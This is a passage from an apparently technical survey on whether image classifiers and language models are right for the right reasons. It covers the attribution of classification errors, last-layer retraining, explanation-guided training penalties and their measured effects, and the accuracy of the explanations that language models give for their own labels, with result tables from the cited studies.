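The 15 per cent is a rough figure, because the program and the panel rarely agreed on which errors were spurious. Of the 52 ViT-3B errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlation, the program put only 7 in that category. It assigned 22 to one of the two categories for similar objects and left 23 unexplained. It also classified as spurious 24 errors that the panel had explained in other ways. Peychev and colleagues report 73 per cent agreement overall on the errors that the program could explain, but most of that agreement is on confusions between similar classes. The rule in step 5 is also indirect,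 since two objects can often appear together without the network relying on one to predict the other. It also ignores the opposite fault, where a network misses an object because its usual surroundings are absent.

Both studies are out of date as descriptions of the best models. More recent audits have re-examined the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's whole validation set with help from several models. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and that 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any class.

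Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested how much new labels for 625 ImageNet classes changed the scores. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which accepts any valid label and counts every answer as correct when a picture has none. But on the 1,894 pictures where a single new label had replaced the old one, GPT-4o scored 38 per cent and EVA-02 only 27. EVA-02 had presumably learned some of the original labellers' habits, so some of its "correct" answers under the old labels repeated their mistakes.

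When the annotators re-examined difficult pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases. So even after careful relabelling, many apparent errors aren't errors. Neither audit sorts the remaining errors by cause, and the shares from the earlier studies may not hold for current models.

### Retraining only the last layer

Once the label is sound, a developer can look for the missing concept inside the network. Most image classifiers have a long first part that turns the input *x* into a list of features *h*₁(*x*), *h*₂(*x*) and so on, and a short last layer that combines them. The score for a class *c* is

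*s*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σₖ *w*(*c*, *k*) *h*ₖ(*x*),

where *w*(*c*, *k*) is the weight of feature *k* for that class and *b*(*c*) is a constant. If a network ignores birds and looks at backgrounds, the features may contain nothing about birds, or they may describe birds well while the weights favour the background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which it was:

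1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Train a new last layer on a smaller set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.
4. Measure accuracy separately for each combination, and report the lowest.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In about 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. The other datasets are CelebA, where most blond people are women; MNLI, where negation is correlated with contradiction; and CivilComments, a set of online comments where the cue is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The table gives the accuracy before and after retraining.

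| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The error rate in the worst group fell by about three-quarters on the two photograph datasets, so most of those errors did not come from missing features. It fell by only a quarter to a third on the two text datasets. The remaining errors on text may come from missing features, disputed labels or an imperfect new last layer.

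Kirichenko and colleagues ran a simpler test on Waterbirds that needed no retraining. They trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It got only 38.4 per cent right in its worst group, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained from the start on pictures with grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent, so the biased network could recognise the birds almost as well once the original backgrounds were gone.

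The networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet or a large body of text, so they may have learned the useful features there. This does not affect whether the knowledge was present, but it leaves open what networks can learn from biased data alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. When the top half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or a truck. In that case the network probably had not learned the difference, or had stored it in a form that a single layer could not use.

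Recovery was also incomplete on a more natural problem. Given pictures whose texture suggests one object and shape another, an ordinary ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent.

The results are good evidence that useful features were present, but weaker evidence about whether the network had learned how to use them. The new last layer learns from new labelled examples, so it may learn the relation between a feature and a class for the first time. Missing relations should count as missing knowledge, so retraining can't completely rule out missing knowledge. The method also needs a set of examples sorted by cue, so someone must already have identified the cue.

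Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasons either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise accuracy in the worst group while the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Supplying the evidence

A researcher can point out the right evidence to a text classifier and see whether its error disappears. Elbakian and Carton (2025) did this in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* with two older language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify the label.

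They first asked each model to quote its evidence and then give a label. For every wrong label, they checked whether the model had quoted most of the human evidence. They then gave the model the document again, along with the human evidence, and recorded whether the label was now correct. The table gives the number of errors in each group, for GPT-4 and then for Gemini.

| Task | Missed the evidence, corrected when given it | Missed it, still wrong | Quoted the evidence, corrected when given it | Quoted it, still wrong |
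|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: is this answer to a reading question true? | 5, 6 | 10, 11 | 9, 5 | 17, 15 |
| SciFact: does a paper's abstract support a claim? | 5, 9 | 7, 10 | 30, 24 | 8, 5 |
| WikiAttack: is a comment a personal attack? | 0, 5 | 5, 4 | 26, 40 | 46, 39 |
| HealthFC: does research support a health claim? | 40, 24 | 4, 19 | 7, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Evidence Inference: did a treatment change an outcome? | 5, 15 | 6, 6 | 3, 6 | 5, 11 |

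Overall, slightly more than half the errors disappeared with either model. On HealthFC, the models most often overlooked evidence that they could interpret once they had it. On MultiRC, they more often misread the evidence, quoting the right passage but drawing the wrong conclusion. Elbakian and Carton interpret the errors in the fourth column as cases of confounding evidence, where the model found the right passage but also relied on others.

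That interpretation is doubtful for WikiAttack and probably for SciFact. People marked evidence only in attacks, so a harmless comment has no marked evidence for a model to miss. This would explain why GPT-4's wrong answers on WikiAttack had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of only 0.18, since it would have been quoting supposed attacks from comments in which people had marked none. Supplying an empty list of evidence also hints at the answer. GPT-4 scored 81 per cent on WikiAttack with the document and the evidence, but 92 per cent with the evidence alone.

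Some errors may also have disappeared by chance, because both models ran at settings that make their answers vary. Running each item again with nothing added would show how many errors disappear this way. On MultiRC, GPT-4 scored 88.7 per cent with the evidence and 89.3 per cent with solved examples and no evidence, so although the evidence helped on some items, it did not raise the overall score.

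Elbakian and Carton also tested whether a model needed the evidence it had missed, by deleting that evidence from the document. GPT-4 had missed most of the human evidence in 150 HealthFC items, counting both right and wrong answers. In 97 of these, it gave the correct label both with the evidence supplied and with it deleted, so either the document held other usable evidence or GPT-4 could answer without any. It failed both times in only 2. Low overlap with a human rationale is therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge.

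A tester can ask the program about the evidence instead of supplying it. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, did this with Pythia, a program from 2018 that answers questions about pictures. For each question that required some reasoning, such as whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, they collected simpler questions about what the picture shows, such as whether the banana is mostly green or yellow. Without seeing the picture, crowd workers could answer 89.3 per cent of the main questions when they were given the simpler questions and their answers, compared with 52 per cent when they were not.

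Pythia got the main question wrong but the simpler one right in 17.4 per cent of pairs. It had apparently identified the banana as yellow without inferring that it was ripe. In another 12.8 per cent, it got both wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues do not judge its reasoning in those pairs, since a program that misidentifies the colour might also fail to link colour to ripeness. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question can be luck, so the 17.4 per cent probably includes some errors of perception.

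### Ignorance and error in language models

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, drew the same distinction for language models that answer factual questions from memory. They asked three small models each question six times, after three solved examples. They counted a model as ignorant of a fact if it never gave the correct answer and as knowing the fact if it was right all six times, and they excluded questions with mixed results. When a model knew the fact by this test, they changed the prompt to see whether it would still answer correctly.

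| Change to the prompt | Known facts that the models then got wrong |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual | 4–12% |
| A request in the voice of some character | 4–13% |
| A story, with typing errors, about a weak student taking a hard test | 4–14% |
| Three solved examples with wrong answers | 11–24% |

For example, one model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful. Someone who saw only the second answer would have concluded that the model didn't know.

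Simhi and colleagues then added a line that told the models to be factual whatever was wrong with the text. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but only 1 to 3 per cent of the errors from ignorance. They conclude that a better prompt may help a model that has the fact, but that a model that lacks it needs an outside source or should decline to answer. The advice is sensible, but the experiment's design favoured it to some extent. Each model had just answered the questions on known facts correctly six times, so almost any change of wording might have restored some of those answers. The added line was also very similar to the instruction in the table's top row, which had produced errors.

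The cause of an error also depends on the model. Among facts that two models both knew, the ones each got wrong after the prompt changed overlapped very little. A list of hard questions therefore can't show which errors come from ignorance, and each model needs its own test. Simhi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish correct answers, errors on known facts and errors from ignorance. These classifiers were too unreliable for sorting single errors. They were right about half the time in the milder settings and 60 to 70 per cent of the time after the wrong examples, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

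*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) fixes in advance whether the information needed for an answer is available to the model. One type of question asks for a value that a supplied document doesn't contain, so nobody has to infer from repeated answers that the information was missing. The paper judges whether the response was appropriate in that situation. It also separates wrong answers given with high confidence, which are unknown unknowns whatever their cause, from wrong answers that express doubt.

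### Assigning an error to a cause

These experiments suggest a procedure for the kitchen that a network calls a laundry room.

1. Ask several competent people which labels fit the picture, without telling them which one the network chose. If they accept "laundry room", or can't agree, the label is at fault or in dispute.
2. Test whether the network can detect ovens at all. Show it ovens on a plain background, or train a new last layer to detect them from balanced examples. If it fails in every test, it probably hasn't learned the concept.
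3. Cover the oven in the original picture and compare the scores. If the "kitchen" score falls, the network had counted the oven correctly and something else outweighed it. If the "laundry room" score falls, it had misread the oven. If neither changes, it probably didn't use the oven here.
4. Cover the objects that might have outweighed the oven, one at a time and then together. If the label changes to "kitchen", the network had what it needed.
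5. Repeat each test on similar pictures, and cover irrelevant areas of the same size for comparison. With a language model, also run the unchanged prompt several times.

The second step is better at showing that a concept is present than that it is absent, because a different test might find what earlier tests missed. The third step can mislead when either of two objects is sufficient for the decision, since covering only one changes nothing. Covering part of a picture also makes it unusual, and the network may be reacting to the grey patch.

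The cause of some errors will remain unclear after all five steps. A network may detect ovens in good light but miss them in shadow, much as a language model may get a fact right three times out of six, and neither "learned" nor "not learned" describes such partial knowledge well. Two causes can also occur together, as when a network detects the oven only weakly and the chair would have outweighed it anyway. And if a network detects ovens but gives them no weight for any room, the tests can't show whether it never learned the relation or whether training displaced it with an easier cue.

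## Attempts to train classifiers to use the right evidence

Training on more photographs with correct labels may not stop a classifier from relying on a logo, or from giving an oven too little weight, if several rules still fit the labels equally well. Explanation-guided training therefore adds human rationales, such as an outline of the oven or a mark showing that the logo should be ignored.

### A penalty on marked features

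Ross and colleagues proposed one of the earliest methods of this kind for neural networks, in the same paper that defined "right for the right reasons". An annotator marks features of a training example, such as pixels, that should not affect the answer. Let *A*ᵢ be 1 if feature *x*ᵢ is marked and 0 if it isn't. Let *y*ₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let *ŷ*ₖ be the probability that the network gives to class *k*. Training then looks for the internal numbers θⱼ that give the smallest total of three terms, with the first two summed over all training examples:

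- the label term, −Σₖ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ
- the penalty, λ₁ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)²
- the regulariser, λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The label term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The penalty is large when slightly changing a marked feature would greatly change the network's log probabilities. The regulariser, a standard part of training, discourages large internal numbers. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much the last two terms count.

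A very small classifier shows how the terms interact. It has two inputs, one for an oven and one for the logo, each equal to 1 if the object is present. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and gives "kitchen" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). The training photograph shows a kitchen with both objects, and the annotator has marked the logo. For this classifier, the derivative in the penalty is (1 − 2*p*) times the logo's weight. The table compares three pairs of weights, with λ₁ set to 0.1 and λ₂ to 0.01. Each pair gives a score of 2 and therefore a probability of 0.88.

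| Weights | Label term | Penalty | Regulariser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo 2, oven 0 | 0.127 | 0.232 | 0.040 | 0.399 |
| Logo 1, oven 1 | 0.127 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.205 |
| Logo 0, oven 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.167 |

The label term doesn't distinguish between the three classifiers. The one that uses both objects would have the lowest total, 0.147, without the penalty, but adding the penalty makes the total lowest for the one that uses only the oven.

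Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features instead. They decided against it because a confident classifier's gradients should often be small even on relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because annotators make mistakes.

Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-back data, but those data often contain the same spurious cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the label term. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a far larger one reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

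Their main test used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square indicated the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An unguided network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. This shows that the network's behaviour changed, because it could do well on the test pictures only by using the digit itself.

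The method works even when only some examples are marked. In an artificial task, either of two rules gave the right answer, and a network trained without marks always learned the same one. Marking about 1,000 examples, 5 per cent of the data, made it learn the other. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### Looking for other classifiers without annotations

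Sometimes nobody knows the right reason, or nobody can easily mark it. For these cases, Ross and colleagues train a series of classifiers that each rely on something different:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. On each training example, mark the features with the largest gradients. The researchers often used a cut-off of two-thirds of the largest one.
3. Train a new classifier with the penalty on these features.
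4. Add the new classifier's own strongest features to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

An expert then examines the series and chooses the classifier with the best reasons. On the decoy digits, the second classifier matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys. By the last round, some classifiers were using the grey squares again. On the combined flower and tumour data, later classifiers did worse in training but better on test data without the flower measurements. On messages from two newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

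The procedure moves away from whatever the network learned first, whether that was right or wrong. It worked quickly on the digits because the network had learned the decoy first. If the network had learned the digit's shape first, the second classifier would have had to rely on worse evidence. So an expert can use the method to find several rules that fit the labels, but not to choose between them.

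### Whether removing a wrong reason leaves a right one

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that penalising wrong reasons need not teach right ones. For example, suppose the small kitchen classifier has a third input for white light, which also accompanies the kitchens and which nobody has marked. A classifier with a weight of 2 on the light and zero on the oven and the logo has a total of 0.167, the same as the one that uses the oven. The annotator could mark the light as well, but other unmarked cues may remain.

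*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for this objection. It compared six methods on decoy digits, on pictures of clothing with similar decoys, and on photographs of skin, some of which contained a coloured patch. On the skin photographs, Ross's penalty halved the input gradients' activation in the patches, from 33.2 to 16.6 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 88 per cent. The maps now highlighted dark corners in some photographs, a cue the researchers had not known about, so the penalty may have exposed another wrong reason.

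Rewarding the right reason has the opposite weakness. HINT, one of the six methods, rewards a network for attributions inside the correct region. The table shows test accuracy (%) for HINT, Ross's penalty and a method that adds altered copies of the training pictures to counteract the decoy.

| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Decoys, no guidance | 78.9 | 58.3 |
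| Decoys, Ross's penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Decoys, HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| Decoys, altered copies added | 98.9 | 87.7 |

HINT did not improve the clothing classifier, presumably because a network can attend to the garment and still use the decoy. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of feedback.

Arbitrary feedback should make no difference to accuracy, but when it was tested, one method, CDEP, improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points. Correct feedback improved it by 18.2 points, so CDEP's success on the digits owed little to the annotators' knowledge.

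Tao and Shokri have two further objections to penalties. Attributions are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and the label term and the penalty may pull the same internal numbers in opposite directions. Their own method does without attributions and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the whole network on the labels in the ordinary way.
2. Hide everything in the picture except the region that explains the label, and record the features that the network computes from that region. Then adjust one added layer so that it turns the features of the full picture into something closer to the recorded ones.

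The added layer learns to filter out whatever doesn't come from the explanation. The second step changes only this layer, so it can't undo what the rest of the network learned in the first step.

They tested the method on very small training sets with three tasks: telling foxes from cats in simple drawings by head shape, telling whether a triangle points up, and telling two similar birds apart by beak size. In some versions, they added small squares whose position or colour revealed the class in training, but left them out of the test pictures. The table shows average test accuracies in per cent.

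| Task and number of training pictures | Labels only | Ross's penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 50 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| Fox or cat, 1,000 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Fox or cat, 1,000, with squares | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| Triangle, 100 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| Triangle, 100, with squares | 60.6 | 57.5 | 78.4 |
| Birds, 60 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| Birds, 60, with squares | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |

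To check the reasons without saliency maps, Tao and Shokri made new test pictures that shared only the right evidence with the old ones. For example, they removed the bodies from the foxes and cats, leaving only the head, a triangle or a circle. After training on 500 drawings, their networks scored 89.0 per cent on these shapes, compared with 76.4 per cent for networks trained on labels alone. This is fairly direct evidence that their networks had learned more about heads.

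But the squares still lowered the method's accuracy on 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, from 90.3 to 72.8 per cent. More data didn't help, since accuracy with squares was already 72.9 per cent with 50 drawings. The networks had learned to use the heads without learning to ignore the squares. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they can't make a network use only the right reasons.

Ross's penalty did much worse here than in Friedrich and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the training sets were tiny or because the annotations marked the right evidence rather than the cue. Friedrich and colleagues think it is usually easier for a person to name a wrong reason than a right one, while Tao and Shokri think the reverse. The answer seems to depend on whether someone has already spotted the cue, since a person can easily mark a logo they have noticed but can't list in advance every cue a network might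 find.

Tao and Shokri argue that explanations are worth their cost because they reduce the number of pictures a developer needs at least threefold. By their estimate, a label costs 1.2 cents and an outlined region costs 3.6 cents. A picture with both therefore costs four times as much as one with only a label, so a threefold reduction wouldn't cover the extra cost. Their results suggest larger reductions, however, when there are 100 pictures or fewer.

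### Better maps without better behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested more systematically whether guidance changes a network or only its explanations, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*. They pasted pictures of clothing from a collection called Fashion-MNIST onto photographic backgrounds from CIFAR-10, varying the size, angle and position of each garment. The network had to identify the garment from ten kinds. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures:

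- a coloured square in the upper left corner;
- a type of background, such as one CIFAR-10 class for each kind of garment;
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The cue matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training pictures. In one test set it matched in 10 per cent of pictures, the level expected by chance. The human rationale was the exact outline of the garment.

They compared four training objectives, each of which adds a term, weighted by λ, to the ordinary label term. *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label, ξ is the attribution map of the correct class (scaled to sum to 1), and *E* is the garment's outline as a binary mask.

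| Objective | What it rewards | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Correct labels for the garment alone on a plain background | Label term for *f*(garment only) and *y* |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when the garment is covered | Divergence of *f*(garment covered) from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | Little attribution outside the garment | Sum of ξ over the pixels where *E* is 0 |
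| Alignment | A map with the shape of the garment | 1 − cosine similarity of ξ and *E* |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the outline to make new training pictures. Invariance and Alignment use it to correct the attribution map, which in this experiment was the input gradient. The researchers also combined all four. They trained two networks, an ordinary convolutional one from scratch and a transformer that had already learned from ImageNet, and used four measures:

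- *Robustness* is accuracy on the test pictures with random cues.
- *Reliance* is accuracy on pictures of the garment alone minus accuracy on pictures of the cue alone.
- *Plausibility* is the share of the attribution that falls on the garment.
- *Faithfulness* compares two ways of spoiling a picture, 5 per cent of the pixels at a time for most attribution methods. One starts with the pixels that the map ranks highest and the other with those it ranks lowest. If the map is faithful, the network should change its answer much sooner in the first case. The score gives early steps the most weight.

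The unguided networks used the cues, as intended. The more often the cue matched the garment in training, the worse they did when the cue became random. Guidance made no notable difference when the data contained no cue.

Sufficiency raised accuracy most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and made networks rely less on the cue and more on the garment. It worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds that matched the garment 95 per cent of the time. Isolating the garment removes both of those cues but not a colour cast, which covers the garment too, so the gains for the colour cast were smaller and less regular. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy. It sometimes made networks worse at recognising the cue alone, but often did the same for the garment alone. Combining all four improved some results for the square but was not reliably better than using them separately.

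Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. The 14-point gain is less impressive than it seems, because the Invariance term is the share of attribution outside the garment, so training directly optimised the plausibility score for input gradients. Maps made with closely related methods improved in much the same way. Maps made with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the picture and observe the output, improved less, and less consistently. Friedrich and colleagues had similarly found that Ross's penalty reduced activation in the decoy to zero on the decoy clothing when measured with input gradients, but that it was still 27.4 per cent when measured with LIME.

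Faithfulness followed no general pattern. When the background matched the garment 95 per cent of the time, Sufficiency improved the convolutional network's accuracy and its reliance on the garment, but all six attribution methods became less faithful. When the coloured square matched the garment equally often, the combined objective improved robustness, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but faithfulness again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the attribution maps towards the garment more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. The unguided network's maps could be highly faithful because they highlighted the square, which the network used.

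This is a serious problem for anyone certifying that a classifier has the right reasons. An inspector who approves classifiers whose saliency maps cover the garment would favour Invariance and Alignment, although Sufficiency did more to stop networks from using the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An inspector who knows that the developer trained on saliency maps should therefore discount good ones. High faithfulness wouldn't show that the classifier has the right reasons either, because an unguided network's maps can also be highly faithful. Changing the cue and observing the output is a safer test.

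Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that planted cues are simpler than natural ones, that they used only the input gradient to guide training, and that they did not tune the combined objective as a whole. They also doubt whether their faithfulness score measures the right thing for guided networks. Another problem is that they chose each objective's weight by its accuracy on the pictures with random cues, then reported accuracy on those same pictures. Picking the best of several results this way tends to exaggerate small gains, so the 1.6-point figure may be too high. A developer who doesn't know the cue would have no such pictures to use when choosing the weight.

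### Labelled examples of each concept

A garment's outline shows a network where to look but not what it should see there. That is no help against a reasoning shortcut, in which the classifier looks at a pedestrian and reports a red light. For this problem, Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave the recogniser a few labelled examples of each concept as *prototypes*. The recogniser turns every image into a list of numbers. The prototype for the digit 3 is the average list for the labelled 3s, and a new image counts as a 3 to the extent that its list is close to that average. If *d*ₖ is the distance to prototype *k*, the probability of concept *k* is

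exp(−*d*ₖ²) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ²).

If two concepts are at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. The remaining images have only a final label. Training on them still pushes the recogniser to satisfy the rule, but the size of each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to each prototype.

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for recognising the concepts with DeepProbLog, a standard neuro-symbolic model. The middle row is for an ordinary recogniser that first trained on the labelled examples and, for the digits and shapes, on more than 150 altered copies of them.

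| Concept labels and recogniser | Sums of two digits | Patterns of coloured shapes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 4 | 25 | 8 |
| Labelled examples, ordinary recogniser | 55 | 91 | 5 |
| Labelled examples, prototypes | 96 | 94 | 16 |

One labelled image per concept was enough for the digits and the shapes. Comparison with the ordinary recogniser shows that the prototypes helped a great deal with the digits, while most of the improvement on the shapes came from having labelled examples at all. The result for driving is weak. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, but the score rose only from 8 to 16 per cent, with a spread of about 15 points between training runs. The prototypes did reduce how often the recogniser merged different concepts.

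The method depends on images of the same concept forming a cluster. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that if they do, and the clusters are separate, labelling one example per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept occurs. Handwritten digits cluster well, but the reasons for a driver's decision probably don't. The method also needs an example of nearly every concept. Leaving out one concept reduced the score on the coloured shapes from 94 to 65 per cent, and leaving out two reduced it to 42.

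### Hiding the evidence a network already uses

A network can rely on good evidence and still know too little. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, give the example of a swan, which a person can recognise by its head, its neck or its wings. A network that has learned only the head may fail when the head is hidden. Their remedy, a form of *counterfactual augmentation*, needs no human rationales:

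1. Pick a class that the network considers a likely alternative, such as a coot for a picture of a goose.
2. Search for the regions whose removal does most to move the network from the correct class to the alternative.
3. Keep a set of regions only if weakening it reduces the correct class's lead but leaves the network's answer correct.
4. Fill those regions with a mixture of blurred detail and average colour.
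5. Train on the altered picture with its original label, along with the original picture.

The network then has to get the answer from the remaining evidence. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP. "Renditions" are cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. Grad-CAM is a common gradient-based attribution method.

| Training | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches |
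|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 31.6 | 33.9 |
| Regions chosen by Grad-CAM | 71.6 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| Regions chosen by the new search | 72.4 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| New search and mixed filling | 77.1 | 49.7 | 38.0 |

CLIP's improvement of 18 points on renditions is large, and other networks gained much less. A ResNet-101 gained 1.6 points, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 79 per cent. Most of CLIP's improvement came from how the regions were filled, not from the search for important ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that filled randomly chosen regions, so it isn't clear how much the choice of evidence matters.

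They also trained only the final layer, on CLIP's fixed features, so the classifier's gains came from features CLIP already had, as in last-layer retraining.

Better recognition of sketches and cartoons suggests that the classifiers learned to use more of the available evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence was good. If a network recognises a swan by its head and the program blurs the head, the network can learn to use the neck or the water, since both reduce the error equally. Unless a person specifies which evidence is acceptable, the method could make a classifier more accurate while giving it another wrong reason for its decisions.

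### Why some guidance changes behaviour

The methods that most clearly changed the network's behaviour altered its training inputs or gave it new facts to learn. Sufficiency trained it on the garment without the cue, and the prototypes supplied the names of the concepts. A network can't fit such examples by changing only its explanations.

Ross's penalty seems to be an exception, since it acts on gradients and still restored accuracy on the decoy pictures. One likely reason is that the annotators marked the decoy itself. Another may be that the penalty applies to the absolute size of the gradients, whereas Invariance penalises only the share of attribution that falls outside the garment. If a network's total sensitivity is 2 units inside the garment and 2 outside, half the attribution falls outside. If training raises the inside figure to 18, the outside share drops to 10 per cent, although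 the network is still just as sensitive to the background.

The strength of the penalty may matter too. Ross and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ₁, to 1,000 in most experiments to make the penalty as large as the label term. Dembinsky and colleagues used weights of at most 1, and their Invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the label term. They considered this range sufficient because the maps had stopped changing, but a heavier penalty might still have changed the network's behaviour. Their results are therefore good evidence that a network's maps can improve much more than its behaviour, but weaker evidence that penalties on attributions can't change behaviour.

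Ross's penalty may not be necessary even where it works. Someone who can mark a decoy in every picture can usually also remove or vary it, and in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, training on altered copies worked about as well as the penalty on both digits and clothing. But the penalty needed fewer annotations, only a few dozen in some of their tests, and did not require anyone to work out what a picture should look like without the decoy.

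## Reasons that language models give for their own classifications

The image classifiers in the training experiments gave only a label, so researchers had to use maps and altered pictures to work out what the classifiers had relied on. A language model can write a reason along with its label, and so can a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Researchers can then grade the label and the reason separately as right or wrong, and count the decisions in each of the four combinations.

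### Counting answers and stated reasons

In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to classify texts as written by a person or by a language model, and to explain each classification. Three of the co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, judged whether the explanations were accurate. The table gives the counts for two of the models, each on 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts.

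| | GPT-4o | LLaMA3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accurate explanation | 92 | 72 |
| Right answer, inaccurate explanation | 50 | 44 |
| Wrong answer, accurate explanation | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong answer, inaccurate explanation | 48 | 67 |

More than a third of each model's right answers came with an inaccurate explanation. GPT-4o recognised human writing more often than machine writing, but its explanations for human writing were more often inaccurate. It correctly identified 78 human texts and explained 37 of them inaccurately, compared with 13 of the 64 machine-written texts it correctly identified. In some of the tests the models could also answer "undecided", and the paper is inconsistent about whether these counts come from those tests.

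When GPT-4o gave a right answer and a bad explanation, the explanation nearly always cited a feature that doesn't distinguish human writing from machine writing. For example, a model called a text machine-written because it contained errors such as "The book were interesting", although people are more likely than language models to make such errors. Only 2 per cent of these explanations cited features that weren't in the text.

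In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a much larger biology test that a program grades. Each question describes a type of cell and a change to it, such as adding a drug or turning down a gene. The model must predict whether another gene's activity will go up, go down or stay the same, and list the chain of effects that leads to this result. In a simplified example, a drug inhibits gene A, A activates B, and B activates C. The drug therefore lowers the activity of B and then of C, so the answer for C is "down".

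Kim and colleagues took reference chains from databases of known gene interactions, keeping only those that led to the result observed in experiments. A model's reason counts as correct if it meets three conditions:

- it lists at least one link;
- the links form a connected path from the change to the gene in the question;
- they include at least half of the links in the reference chain.

They tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before and after two kinds of further training. In fine-tuning, the model learned from examples with labels and written reasons. In reinforcement learning, it produced several responses to each question, and training made the responses with the highest reward more likely. The table covers 29,477 questions.

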